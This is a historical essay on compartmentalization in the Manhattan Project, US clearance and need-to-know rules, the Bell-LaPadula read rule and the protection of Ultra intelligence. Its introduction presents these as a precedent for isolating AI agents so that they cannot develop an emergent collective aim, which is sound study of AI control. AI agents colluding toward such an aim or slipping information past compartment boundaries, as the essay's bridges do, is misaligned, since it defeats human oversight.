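# Compartmentalization in secret weapons projects and intelligence agencies as a precedent for isolating AI agents

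## Clearances, compartments and need-to-know

Compartmentalization divides secret information into separate bodies, called compartments, and admits people to each one individually, so that even a trusted employee learns only what the job requires. No general clearance, however high, gives access to a compartment. The United States ran the Manhattan Project, its Second World War program to build an atomic bomb, on this principle. Its intelligence agencies and armed forces still divide their most sensitive work in much the same way.

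This history interests people concerned with AI because firms now run many AI agents at once. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and often exchanging messages with other agents. The main fear here is that a group of agents will develop an emergent collective aim, meaning a goal they pursue together although no human gave it to them. Leaks to an enemy are a lesser concern. If agents must share knowledge and communicate before such an aim can form, limiting what each one knows and which others it can contact might prevent it. This approach might also fail, or its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. Secret programs restricted human staff in these ways for decades, and their records give some idea of what the restrictions achieved.

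### From vetting to debriefing

Under *Executive Order 12968* (1995), investigators first look into a new employee's past, and the employee must consent in writing to searches of bank records, credit reports and records of foreign travel. The consent lasts as long as the employee has access to classified information and for three years afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016), the person's history must contain positive evidence of loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgment, as well as freedom from conflicting allegiances.

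If the officials who review the file are satisfied, they grant a clearance, which is a judgment that the government may trust the person with secrets up to a given level. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave" damage.

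A clearance alone does not give anyone access to a compartment. American intelligence agencies call compartmented material Sensitive Compartmented Information, and the Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012, amended 2020) describes how people gain access to it. A security officer interviews the nominee, who should normally have more than a year left in the job, and a senior intelligence official confirms that the work requires the material. Once the nominee's eligibility is settled, the officer describes the compartment in general terms, lets the nominee read the relevant law and raise objections, and asks the nominee to sign a nondisclosure statement in front of a witness. Nobody may press the nominee to sign, but anyone who declines is denied access. The statement binds the signer for life, and the government keeps the form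 for at least 70 years or until the signer dies.

The officer explains what the compartment protects only after the person has signed. Insiders call this formal admission and explanation being "read in", and the manual calls it "indoctrination". The sequence is sensible because someone who heard the secret first could refuse to sign and would still know it.

The officer then records the admission in a central database, which serves as the access list. Officials also use it to track refusals, suspensions and departures. The new member learns how to find out who else is on the list, because ordinary staff do much of the checking. Under the 1995 order, anyone who holds a classified document must verify that the person asking for it is eligible and needs it, and must challenge requests that do not look well-founded.

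Under the President's 2009 order, a classified document shows its classification level, who classified it and why, and when the secrecy should end. The originating agency also marks which portions are classified and which are not. If the document belongs to a compartment, the compartment's name appears next to the level. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) gives the example "SECRET, NUCLEAR" for a document in a compartment that holds everything on nuclear weapons. Some documents also state that they may not be distributed further without the originator's approval.

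A document usually has the same classification as its most secret paragraph, but sometimes the whole needs more protection than any of its parts. Landwehr gives the example of a picture of the Statue of Liberty captioned "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". The picture and caption could each be unclassified alone, but the combination might be top secret.

Employees lose access when they no longer need it, whether because of a new posting, a reorganization or retirement. The officer then debriefs the employee, also called reading them out, and they review the espionage laws, the lifelong duty of secrecy and the duty to report anyone who asks about the information. The employee signs a memorandum and the officer updates the database. For people who need a compartment only for one task, such as reservists on an exercise, the Department of Defense allows access for up to 180 days and sets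 the debriefing date at the start. Debriefed employees can no longer see the files, but they still remember what was in them, and the government has only the signed promise and criminal law to keep them from disclosing it.

Outside intelligence, the parallel arrangement is the special access program, a classified program with stricter access rules than its secrecy level alone would impose. Apart from the President, only the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General, the heads of the Departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy, and these officials' principal deputies may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level would not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07*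 (2025) sets out the armed forces' procedures for such programs.

### Can this person be trusted, and does the work require it?

A clearance means the government has decided it can trust a person. Need-to-know is a separate rule that limits cleared people to the information their assigned work requires, so it can exclude even people whom everyone trusts completely. The Department of Defense states that rank, title or position alone gives nobody a need to know, so a general with a Top Secret clearance is not entitled to see the files of a project they have no part in.

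Different people also make the two decisions, and at different times. A central office grants a clearance based on a general judgment of the person, and reviews it every few years. Need-to-know concerns one person and one piece of information, so it has to be decided repeatedly. Under the President's 1995 order, "an authorized holder" of the information makes that decision, and in practice this is often a colleague. Landwehr calls these restrictions "imprecise but important". They depend on employees being willing to refuse each other, even though doing so is awkward.

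Compartments remove some of the awkwardness. Officials decide in advance who needs access to a whole subject and list those people, so a guard or a computer can check the list. Members of a compartment must still judge need-to-know among themselves. An engineer on the list for a submarine program may have no reason to see a particular drawing of the hull.

The President's 2009 order also requires agency heads to make classified information as accessible as possible to everyone who meets the conditions for access. Officials can therefore violate the order by withholding too much as well as by sharing too much, although only careless sharing is likely to lead to a criminal trial.

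### The read rule

The part of this system that a list can settle has an exact form. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, worked it out for computers that serve many users with different clearances. Each person has a level and a set of compartments, and so does each document. A person may read a document only if both of these hold:

- the person's level ≥ the document's level
- the person's set of compartments ⊇ the document's set of compartments

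The second line means that the person must belong to every compartment named on the document. One out of two is not enough. Take a document marked Secret, with the compartments NUCLEAR and SUBMARINE, and three people who would like to read it:

| Person | Level | Compartments | May read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Secret | NUCLEAR, SUBMARINE | Yes |
| Admiral | Top Secret | NUCLEAR | No, lacks SUBMARINE |
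| Clerk | Confidential | NUCLEAR, SUBMARINE | No, level too low |

The admiral cannot read the document despite holding a higher clearance than the engineer. Both could read it if it were labeled Secret with no compartments. Levels alone would rank people by how much they can read, but with compartments, each of these two can read papers that the other cannot. The admiral can read Top Secret papers on nuclear weapons, and the engineer can read papers on submarines.

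Bell and LaPadula proved that if nobody is reading anything improper at the start, the system grants each new access only when both conditions hold, and the labels on people and documents stay fixed, then no improper reading ever occurs. If the system was secure before a step, and that step adds only access that satisfies the rule, the system is still secure afterward. The result also holds when a person's level is raised, compartments are added to their set, a document's level is lowered or compartments are removed from it. It does not cover the opposite changes, such as reading someone out of a compartment. If that person already has a file from the compartment open, their access becomes improper when they are read out, and somebody has to take the file away.

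The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone can get work done. A system in which nobody ever reads anything satisfies it, and the two mathematicians pointed out that one could choose rules that keep users from ever gaining access.

A further gap arises when users can write to files as well as read them. Bell and LaPadula describe a user who adds to a file something more secret than its label. A second user, cleared only to the level of the label, can then read it without breaking any rule on reading. Information can leak between compartments in the same way wherever there is a bridge, meaning a person, agent or shared service with access to two or more of them. A manager who oversees both the nuclear and the submarine work is a bridge, and so is a filing room that both groups use. The manager can carry a fact from one side to the other in a badly labelled memo or in conversation, which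 has no label. An organization can hardly do without bridges, since somebody has to combine the work of separate compartments.

Sometimes the goal is to move information to a lower label. A sanitized report is secret information rewritten so that people can use it without learning its source. Such reports matter most in signals intelligence, which involves intercepting communications and, where needed, deciphering them. Someone still has to judge whether the rewriting removed enough, and the read rule doesn't help with that.

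### Three purposes

People defend compartments on three grounds that are easy to blur together, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

One purpose of compartmentalization is to keep secrets from outsiders, and its success at this is judged by what the enemy found out. The main argument is that, as Landwehr puts it, the fewer people know a secret, the easier it is to control how it spreads. Fewer people can drop a careless remark or lose a briefcase. Vetting already does much to reduce the risk of leaks, and compartments reduce it further by limiting how many vetted people know any one thing.

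Another purpose is to limit what one disloyal insider can give away, on the assumption that vetting will sometimes fail. In the Manhattan Project, that was almost certain. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that the project hired thousands of people of every background, so it was likely to take on some potential spies however good its checks were. If a project splits its files evenly among ten compartments and each employee belongs to one, a single spy has legitimate access to a tenth of the files. That share grows with every additional compartment the spy can enter, so it matters a great deal who has access to more than one. A tenth of the files will also often be useful without the rest. Judging how well a system serves this purpose requires comparing what known spies handed over with what their own compartments contained.

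The remaining purpose, keeping insiders from acting together, requires more than secrecy. To act together, people have to find one another, learn that they want the same thing and have some way to talk. They can do all of this without a classified document, so two employees from different compartments could plan a strike without breaking the read rule.

Some wartime rules restricted more than access to documents. The Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves, organized employees into small teams as far as possible and forbade them to inspect or discuss other teams' work. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), workers could talk about their jobs only with designated supervisors. Such rules limit whom a person can talk to, at least about the work, which is closer to what people now propose for AI agents. But they were meant to protect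 information. If they also made it harder for the staff to act together, that was a side effect, and its size has to be judged from what the staff went on to do.

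## How the Manhattan Project divided its knowledge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center quotes his rule from his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*: a worker was to learn "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The rule also required the project to tell people whatever they needed for their work, and Groves and his scientists disagreed about how much that was.

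Groves gave a second reason for dividing the work, which had nothing to do with spies. He wrote that compartments made people "stick to their knitting". The project existed to produce a weapon, and he did not want scientists spending its time on whatever made them curious. Many of his scientists disagreed that people worked best this way.

The workforce was enormous and kept changing. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) took his figures from a once-secret postwar personnel report. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944 and had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Anyone who left and came back would count twice, so the common figure of 600,000 people may be somewhat high. Wellerstein estimates about 485,000 up to the atomic bombings of Japan in August 1945.

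Construction workers at Hanford, one of the main sites, quit or lost their jobs at an average rate of 20% a month. By the end of 1946, more than 560,000 people had left the project. Groves could not watch all of them after they left, so it made sense to let most of them learn very little.

### Sites, badges and code names

Before the Army took charge in 1942, the civilian Office of Scientific Research and Development had divided information mainly among research groups. The Army divided almost everything, starting by splitting the work among separate sites. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Workers at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, the other material a bomb could use. Scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs, and physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical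 Laboratory worked on reactors. A person at Hanford could learn a great deal about making plutonium without learning how to turn it into a weapon.

Within a site, badge color showed roughly how much the wearer could know. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, construction workers, metalworkers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue. Senior physicists and engineers wore white and generally knew the project was building an atomic bomb. At Los Alamos, an inner fence enclosed the laboratories, so a physicist's family could live on the site without ever entering them.

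*Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (Borpujari, 2021) points out that the project also separated teams with the same level of access. Metallurgists and machinists might wear the same color badge and still know nothing of each other's work, so the color worked much like a clearance and each team was much like a compartment.

The Army also compartmentalized its drawings and purchasing. Officials cut up blueprints of the production plants so that each part revealed as little as possible about the whole. They required suppliers to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials across several firms. They gave code names to places, materials and people. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, was A. H. Comas.

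Officials gave staff at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant a plausible but misleading explanation of the process and the product, rather than no explanation at all. Nearly 5,000 men and women learned to run the plant's calutrons, machines that separate forms of uranium with powerful magnets, and nobody told them why. Mary Anne Bufard, who worked in a laundry at Oak Ridge, recalled that her job "just didn't make any sense at all". She said she held each clean uniform up to an instrument, presumably a radiation detector, and sent it back for another wash if she heard clicking.

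Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and laboratories that needed each other's results exchanged them under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Los Alamos director, agreed on terms for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos. The two laboratories would exchange only data that helped the work at both, and nothing on production reactors, military weapons or timetables. The three men named the people who could pass on the data and limited the channels to formal reports, secret letters, and visits or conferences.

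Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person for the most sensitive matters, or where anyone had serious doubts. Because of the agreement, Groves knew exactly which few people carried information between the two sites. Scientists who needed to exchange information that an agreement did not cover had to apply to Groves or to the district engineer, the officer directly under him.

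From late 1943, censors at Los Alamos regularly read incoming and outgoing private mail and removed anything about the location or the work. The physicist Richard Feynman sent his wife coded puzzles until security officers questioned him about them and asked him to stop.

### A security staff that answered to Groves

Groves wanted the people who enforced these rules under his own control. Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life, ran a semi-secret counterintelligence group from an Army intelligence office in the Pentagon, but in practice he answered to Groves. When the War Department decided to transfer domestic counterintelligence to the Army's regional commands from January 1944, Groves moved the group into the project and made Lansdale his special assistant.

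The project eventually had 11 branch intelligence offices, from New York to Pasadena. Undercover agents worked in the project's offices, laboratories and plants. Others, disguised as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, followed suspects outside.

These officers had to look across compartments to do their work. Field teams sent regular reports to one evaluation office, and Groves drew on them when he briefed his superiors. According to the museum, he was the only person who knew about the entire project. The system kept more than 100,000 people from seeing the whole project, so it relied heavily on his judgment.

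Groves was willing to overrule his security officers. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence chief, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month anyway, because he thought Oppenheimer was loyal and essential to the project.

### The Los Alamos colloquium

Oppenheimer wanted fewer divisions in the design work. In October 1942, when he first suggested a separate bomb laboratory to Groves, researchers were still working at universities around the country. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, he testified that he had wanted a place "where people could talk freely with each other" and where theory and experiment could influence one another. He contrasted this with the "waste and frustration and error" of many compartmentalized studies.

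Scientists who came to Los Alamos therefore learned the secret on arrival. Each white-badge scientist received the *Los Alamos Primer*, which set out ideas for the bomb's design, the calculations behind them and the options for detonating it.

Oppenheimer also started a weekly colloquium over the objections of Groves and other military leaders, according to the historian David Kaiser in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Innovation Through Teamwork*. Some leaders had wanted to keep the laboratory's divisions apart so that nobody could learn too much about the whole project.

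Accounts of who could attend differ slightly. Ben Diven, who worked at the laboratory, recalled that any staff member could come, and he supposed that several hundred did. Kaiser describes an audience of people above a certain level of training, and Borpujari describes an audience of people with white badges. All three probably mean the scientific staff, excluding the machinists and technicians who worked alongside them.

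At a typical session, a group leader described the group's work and where it was stuck, then asked who could help. Oppenheimer insisted that speakers could discuss everything. Diven remembered that the useful idea very often came from someone with no connection to the group. Haskell Sheinberg, another veteran, said this was because problems sometimes came from the properties of the materials a group had started with, and a person from another discipline might see that when the group had not.

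Kaiser even says that the work could not have succeeded without the colloquium. That is hard to establish, because there was no comparable laboratory without one, and Diven and Sheinberg were recalling a laboratory they admired. Still, their memories are evidence against Groves's second reason, at least for design work, because the scientist who solved another group's problem did so by looking beyond his own task. Groves may have been closer to right about calutron operators with a fixed routine, although a safety scare at Oak Ridge suggests that plant workers could also know too little.

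Oppenheimer in effect made Los Alamos one large compartment where there might have been dozens of small ones. His scientists still could not discuss the bomb with colleagues at Oak Ridge or with their families, but anyone at the laboratory's meetings could hear about every group's main problems. That would have included any spy on the scientific staff, and the Soviet Union did have spies at Los Alamos.

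### Knowing that there was a secret

Many people fell between the white-badge scientists, who knew about the bomb, and the laundry worker, who knew nothing. Borpujari's study, a conference draft, is mainly about them. He went through more than 3,800 pages of letters, memoirs, interviews and testimony and classified the practices he found as secrecy or openness. Some were neither, and he called these "open secrecy", in which someone deliberately reveals something about a secret without giving it away.

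Recruiters told scientists that Los Alamos was a secret military project of great importance to ending the war, but not what it was making. Groves similarly told the board of du Pont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, that success could shorten the war and prevent tens of thousands of American casualties, but he did not tell them how.

Some people learned only part of the secret. The physicist Joseph Hirschfelder advised on the requirements for a special gun that the designers wanted for a bomb. The gun reminded him of a British device for breaking through the concrete over German submarine pens, so he did not connect it with atomic energy. In a few cases, Groves's staff let people travel between closed sites. The physicist Emilio Segrè, for example, went from Los Alamos to Oak Ridge to sort out a measurement problem.

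Borpujari argues that these halfway positions gave the project some of the benefits of openness at little risk. People who know their work serves something important have more reason to try hard, and they can guess which of their findings might help someone else. The secret stays safe because an outsider would need its many parts and an understanding of how they fit together. A du Pont engineer who knew Hanford made plutonium could still believe a popular rumor that the plutonium was for powering submarines.

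People who were not told the project's purpose could come to hold the scientists in contempt. The officer in charge of more than a thousand technically skilled soldiers at Los Alamos did not know what the laboratory was for. According to the chemist George Kistiakowsky, the officer loudly called the scientists draft dodgers who were there to have fun.

Borpujari describes the middle zone convincingly, but his evidence for its benefits is weaker. He studied one project, which succeeded, so he cannot show that it would have done worse with more secrecy or more openness. He infers the effect on motivation partly from research on NASA employees, who knew what their organization was trying to achieve, whereas most of Groves's workers did not. He also cites better evidence, a 2005 study by Hannah, which found that employees of high-technology firms felt more obliged to protect sensitive information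 when they had access to it under strict rules than when they had no access at all.

Even a hint about a secret can help an enemy. In late 1943 several Tennessee newspapers reported that Brigadier General Thomas Frazier, who ran the draft in that state, had mentioned secret work at Oak Ridge on "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". Frazier revealed nothing technical, and recruiters were telling candidates much the same thing in private, but any German agent who read the remark in a newspaper would have learned where to look. The Office of Censorship had the articles withdrawn before they spread widely.

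### What Germany and Japan learned

Germany seems to have found out very little about the Manhattan Project. The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) examines the transcripts. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, several did not believe it. Werner Heisenberg, their most famous physicist, suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed his own government. Two days before the bombing, Walter Gerlach, an administrator of the German program, had said that all the information they received on enemy uranium research was "absurd".

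Wellerstein points out weaknesses in the transcripts. Only an English translation survives, and the scientists may have suspected the microphones. Kurt Diebner, who led a separate German research group, hardly spoke, so the transcripts reveal little about how much he knew.

Some information did get through. An informant in Switzerland told Heisenberg about a new American plant for heavy water, a rare form of water useful in some reactors, and the Manhattan Project had built several. Heisenberg also said that in 1944 an official asked him about a rumor that the Americans might drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Wellerstein (2013) notes in *Heisenberg's Dresden story* that he told this story more than once at Farm Hall and that it changed each time. In one version he answered that such a bomb was not possible, and in another that it was "absolutely possible".

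German intelligence was still asking basic questions in early 1945. It sent them to an agent's radio station in the United States, unaware that the FBI controlled both the agent and the station. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, passed the questions to the White House that February. The Germans asked where the Americans produced heavy water, which laboratories used large amounts of uranium and how they shielded their workers, but they did not ask about enrichment.

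Wellerstein thinks the questions came from someone who wanted help with a German reactor and did not know that huge reactors using carbon instead of heavy water already stood at Hanford. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the Allied mission to investigate German nuclear research, also concluded in late 1945 that the enemy had been ignorant of the Allied work.

Much less is known about Japan. Its own small bomb project never enriched enough uranium for a weapon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016). The blog No Pasaran relays a claim that in June 1945 Japanese army intelligence noticed unusual radio call signs from about a dozen American bombers on the Pacific island of Tinian. If true, this would show only that the Japanese had noticed an unusual air unit, not that they knew about its bomb.

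A reader pointed Wellerstein to a Japanese documentary on the subject. He found the report about the air unit interesting, but he saw a gap in the argument and wanted to see the original sources. He also wondered how Japanese intelligence could have concluded by 1945 that the Americans were not enriching uranium, which would have been badly wrong.

### How much did compartments contribute?

Compartments kept most of the workforce from learning what it was building. No one has an exact count, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight* article on why people joined says that "the vast majority" did not know and that only officials and top scientists did. Wellerstein's employment figures fit that description, since contractors at Los Alamos and its related sites employed a couple of thousand people at most. Some workers there, including the machinists, did not know either.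 Mary Lowe Michel, a typist at a uranium plant, found out when the news of Hiroshima broke, and she sat in her dormitory room and cried while crowds danced in the streets.

It is much harder to say whether the workers' ignorance explains Germany's, because other measures also protected the project. Groves had put his main sites in remote places, where strangers stood out and guards could control the roads. His staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to avoid any mention of atomic energy, uranium and a list of related subjects. Groves wanted to keep out of print anything that might even attract attention to the project, according to a passage of his memoir in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025).

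Loyalty must have helped as well. Security officers could not tell people what they were protecting, so they appealed to the workers' patriotism and concern for the men at the front. Most workers had signed a promise of silence during a war they wanted to win, and many might have kept quiet about the bomb even if they had known about it.

Groves also tried to mislead the Germans. After the Americans caught some newly arrived German agents in 1944, he had a message sent to Berlin that described minor atomic research at certain universities by people who had nothing to do with the project. He reasoned that the Germans would find a small effort easier to believe than none at all. Stan Norris tells the story in *Racing for the Bomb*, his biography of Groves, and quoted it in a comment on Wellerstein's article.

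Above all, Germany did not look very hard. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Their scientists believed they were ahead of everyone else, and Allied counterintelligence had thoroughly compromised their spy networks. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov had much less information than a spy would, but in 1942 he noticed that nobody was publishing on uranium fission any more, not even to cite his own discovery, and he concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Censorship had helped to create this silence, and German scientists could have noticed it too.

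Project leaders reported in early 1944 that they had discovered no Axis espionage against the project. On its own, this is weak evidence that there was none, because the same security staff caught no spy at Los Alamos during the war (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*), and Soviet spies were working there. Evidence from the German side makes the report believable. But if no German agent ever got into a plant, its compartmentalization was never tested against one.

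Los Alamos offers a rough comparison. Its scientists had the fewest internal divisions and the most valuable secrets, yet the German questions of 1945 give no sign that anything had leaked from there to Germany. Fences, censorship and background checks may have been enough against Germany. That doesn't show that Groves could safely have opened up Oak Ridge in the same way, since its workforce was far larger and thousands of people were leaving for other jobs. The Soviet Union had better sources inside the project, and what they handed over is a much harder test of its compartments than anything Germany attempted.

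## How signals intelligence was used without revealing its source

Codebreakers in the Second World War had a harder problem than the Manhattan Project, which could keep its secret from almost everyone until the bomb was ready. A deciphered enemy message is useful only if somebody acts on it, but the action can show the enemy that someone is reading the cipher. If aircraft repeatedly turn up at meeting places the enemy has arranged by radio, the enemy has good reason to change the cipher, which stops the intelligence.

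Britain faced this problem with Enigma, the machine German forces used to encipher radio messages. Polish codebreakers worked out its wiring in the 1930s and passed their methods to the British and French as a German attack approached, according to R. A. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006). By 1945 the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had broken into more than 200 separate Enigma networks, though many only occasionally. Ultra was the Allies' name for intelligence from Enigma and other difficult ciphers.

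The British rules for handling Ultra survive in an agreement that the U.S. War Department (1943) made with Bletchley. According to the rules, a captured document, a prisoner's remark or an ill-considered attack could make the enemy suspicious, and the Allies would then probably lose the source forever on every front. Commanders were therefore not to take any risk with it for a "momentary tactical advantage".

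### From a German radio to an Allied headquarters

Early one morning, American air officers received an Ultra signal about a large number of German vehicles in woods near Marburg, in western Germany. An Army study of how American field commands used Ultra describes the incident. The study is now in the records of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. Several groups handled such a message before it reached a headquarters, and each did a different part of the work.

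Radio operators at listening stations first wrote down enciphered German messages that they could not read. *The History of Hut 6 Vol. 3* records a monthly total of 64,000 message parts around mid-1942.

Messages in German army or air force Enigma went to Hut 6 at Bletchley, where codebreakers tried to find the settings that the German operators were using that day. They often started from a crib, a guess at some of the message's wording, and used it to set up Bombes, machines that tested possible settings far faster than people could. Ratcliff cites a March 1944 Bletchley report showing that staff had solved the settings for a little over half of more than 100,000 non-naval messages. Solving a message took anywhere from almost no time to months.

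Hut 6 passed the deciphered German text to Hut 3, whose staff translated it, interpreted it and decided who should receive it. Hut 3 had separate sections for air, military, naval, research and liaison work, according to the encyclopedia article *Hut 3*. If a place name was hard to make out, the staff labelled their reading a "slight", "fair" or "strong" indication. They marked their own explanations with the word "Comment" so that a commander could tell them apart from the German text. They generally reported facts and left estimates of German intentions to others.

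Bletchley's staff also copied the details of each message onto index cards. Ratcliff describes one massive index that every shift kept up to date, while *Hut 3* lists two, one for the air section and one for the military section. The cards let someone connect a new message with others that different people had deciphered weeks earlier. Ratcliff gives the example of the *Schorndorf*, a ship that seldom used her radio and whose signals the codebreakers never solved. They did solve signals ordering two U-boats to support her, and the Allies used those signals to sink her.

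People inside Bletchley still kept things from one another. Gordon Welchman, who arrived in September 1939 and later ran Hut 6, recalls in *Codebreaking and Signals Intelligence* that the senior codebreaker Dilly Knox told him nothing about how the Poles had learned what they knew about Enigma. Joseph Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top secret NSA study, estimates that thousands of people in Britain and the United States knew the Allies were reading important German signals. Only a very small group knew which networks the Allies were reading, by what method and how quickly. Under the 1943 agreement, Americans who had worked on solving Enigma in Britain could transfer elsewhere only for very urgent reasons.

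Bletchley sent the finished signal by radio, in a special cipher, to a special liaison unit, a small team attached to a field headquarters but controlled from outside it. The unit's commanding officer could go directly to the commander-in-chief and advise him on using the intelligence safely. Under the 1943 rules, the commander of an army or air force could share Ultra only with his personal representative and his senior intelligence and operations officers. They had to burn each message as soon as they acted on it, and they could not take any out of the headquarters.

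In Europe, the American commands added an intelligence officer to receive the signals from the liaison unit and explain them. About 28 men held this job in all, and most were lawyers in civilian life. They typically worked from a guarded tent or trailer, and each morning they briefed the few people cleared to receive the intelligence. They did not fully belong to the headquarters they served, which helped when they had to tell a general that he was breaking the rules.

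### A second source for every attack

The officers who received the Marburg signal could not send bombers straight to the woods, because the rules barred attacks on a specific land or sea target revealed by Ultra unless aircraft or ground troops had also scouted it. The chief of staff and the air intelligence officer therefore ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and the command redirected a squadron of fighter-bombers to attack. By the end of the day the Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles.

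The flight gave both the Germans and the American pilots an explanation for the attack that didn't involve codebreaking. Under the rules, pilots were supposed to hear only details that were essential to their mission and could have come from another source, such as reconnaissance. A pilot who was shot down and questioned could then tell the Germans everything he knew without revealing that a cipher had been broken.

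Commanders also had to rewrite Ultra as an ordinary order before passing any of it to lower headquarters. The order had to omit the exact time, date and place of any German operation that Ultra had revealed, and it could never name an enemy ship. Bletchley had at first used a simpler disguise, often attributing the intelligence to "Boniface", an imaginary secret agent in German command offices.

A report that mixed Ultra with other intelligence had to receive the same restricted distribution as Ultra itself. The read rule likewise gives a document the label of any compartment it draws on. American officers who wanted to inform colleagues without access to Ultra therefore had to remove it from their reports while keeping what they had learned from it. One officer reviewed the German situation using facts that other sources had reported and Ultra had confirmed, then added information from Ultra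 as if it were his own speculation.

Ultra was often most useful for choosing among other reports. During the Normandy campaign, a captured German pilot said that his unit flew from near a town called Essay. An intelligence officer who was not cleared for Ultra knew of no airfield there, so he proposed bombing the one he knew of at Lessay. The Ultra officer at the higher headquarters knew from deciphered messages that German fighters were at Essay and that the field at Lessay was trenched and plowed up. The command called off the bombing and had the area around Essay photographed. The pictures showed three airfields, including one that had never appeared in Ultra, and the Americans attacked all three the next day.

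Besides reconnaissance, the Allies used attacks on extra targets as cover. In March 1945 a deciphered message revealed that two factories made all the medium howitzer ammunition for the Western Front. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed them within hours and bombed at least two similar targets nearby, so that the Germans would not wonder why the Americans had singled out the two factories.

Officers could not enforce the rules perfectly. According to the Army study, the temptation for a commander to misuse Ultra was "well-nigh irresistible at times", and reminders and written directives did not fully solve the problem. One officer put up a poster that summarized the regulations in five points. Ultra officers also used cover titles such as "Russian Liaison" to deflect curious colleagues, and at several headquarters their secrecy caused enough jealousy to interfere with their work.

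### Many collectors, one place to join the pieces

The system brought together messages from many listening stations, whose operators did not need to know one another's results. Staff in one place could read the deciphered texts side by side and notice that a U-boat's orders and a ship's silence were connected. They sent out only a small, carefully worded part of what they learned, so an intercept operator or a pilot could give away very little.

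In the Manhattan Project, Groves was said to be the only person who knew about everything. Bletchley could not work that way because one man could not have read 100,000 messages a month, so it needed whole shifts of people with access to a great deal. These people connected the compartments, and one of them could have betrayed far more than most field commanders could. The Soviet Union did have spies inside Allied signals intelligence.

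Bletchley relied partly on telling its staff why secrecy mattered. According to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, those who knew the truth understood how much damage a lapse could do. Most Oak Ridge workers got no such explanation during the war.

Restricting distribution also had drawbacks. Some American headquarters received their signals in a cipher so laborious that the same number of clerks could handle only a third as much traffic. Some important messages had to wait while clerks corrected errors. One liaison officer thought this arrangement was backwards, since forward headquarters needed speed the most. Tightly restricted intelligence can also arrive too late or never reach the person who needs it, as people later complained had happened with deciphered Japanese messages before Pearl Harbor.

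### Was Coventry sacrificed?

German bombers devastated Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940. According to the best-known story about protecting Ultra, Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, knew the target in advance and did nothing, because an effective defense might have shown the Germans that Britain was reading Enigma.

*Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) calls the story in its title a myth and traces it to books by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. In the first of these, Winterbotham, a former air force officer who had worked with Ultra, claimed that he had telephoned Churchill's office at three in the afternoon before the raid to say that Coventry was the target.

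He was not a reliable witness. A review on the CIA's website points out that he wrote from memory and calls his book "a prolific source of misinformation". He believed that the Japanese navy used Enigma machines. R. V. Jones, a scientist in air intelligence who received the same decrypts at the same time, said there was no such message. Jones remembered traveling home that evening wondering where the raid would be.

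The British had several clues that a large raid was coming. On 11 November, officials learned that a German prisoner had told his roommate that a colossal raid on Coventry and Birmingham would come between 15 and 20 November, according to an Air Ministry note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"*. By the next day, Enigma messages had shown that a large raid called Moonlight Sonata was imminent, but not where it would take place, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

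Another article from the International Churchill Society adds that in the early hours of 12 November Jones received a decrypt that did name Coventry, along with Wolverhampton and Birmingham. It did not mention Moonlight Sonata, and nobody connected the two. On the morning before the raid, the Air Ministry still expected an attack on London.

In hindsight these clues fit together, but the prisoner had the dates slightly wrong and the decrypt named three cities. The website Ghost Bombers, which works from wartime files, concludes that Ultra gave no unambiguous warning of the date or target and that the British strengthened Coventry's defenses anyway. This evidence doesn't support the idea that Coventry was deliberately sacrificed. If anything failed, it was the piecing together of fragments, which Bletchley later learned to do very well. According to a paper of 20 November 1940, Bletchley had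 only two improved Bombes, and its naval work had stopped for lack of more.

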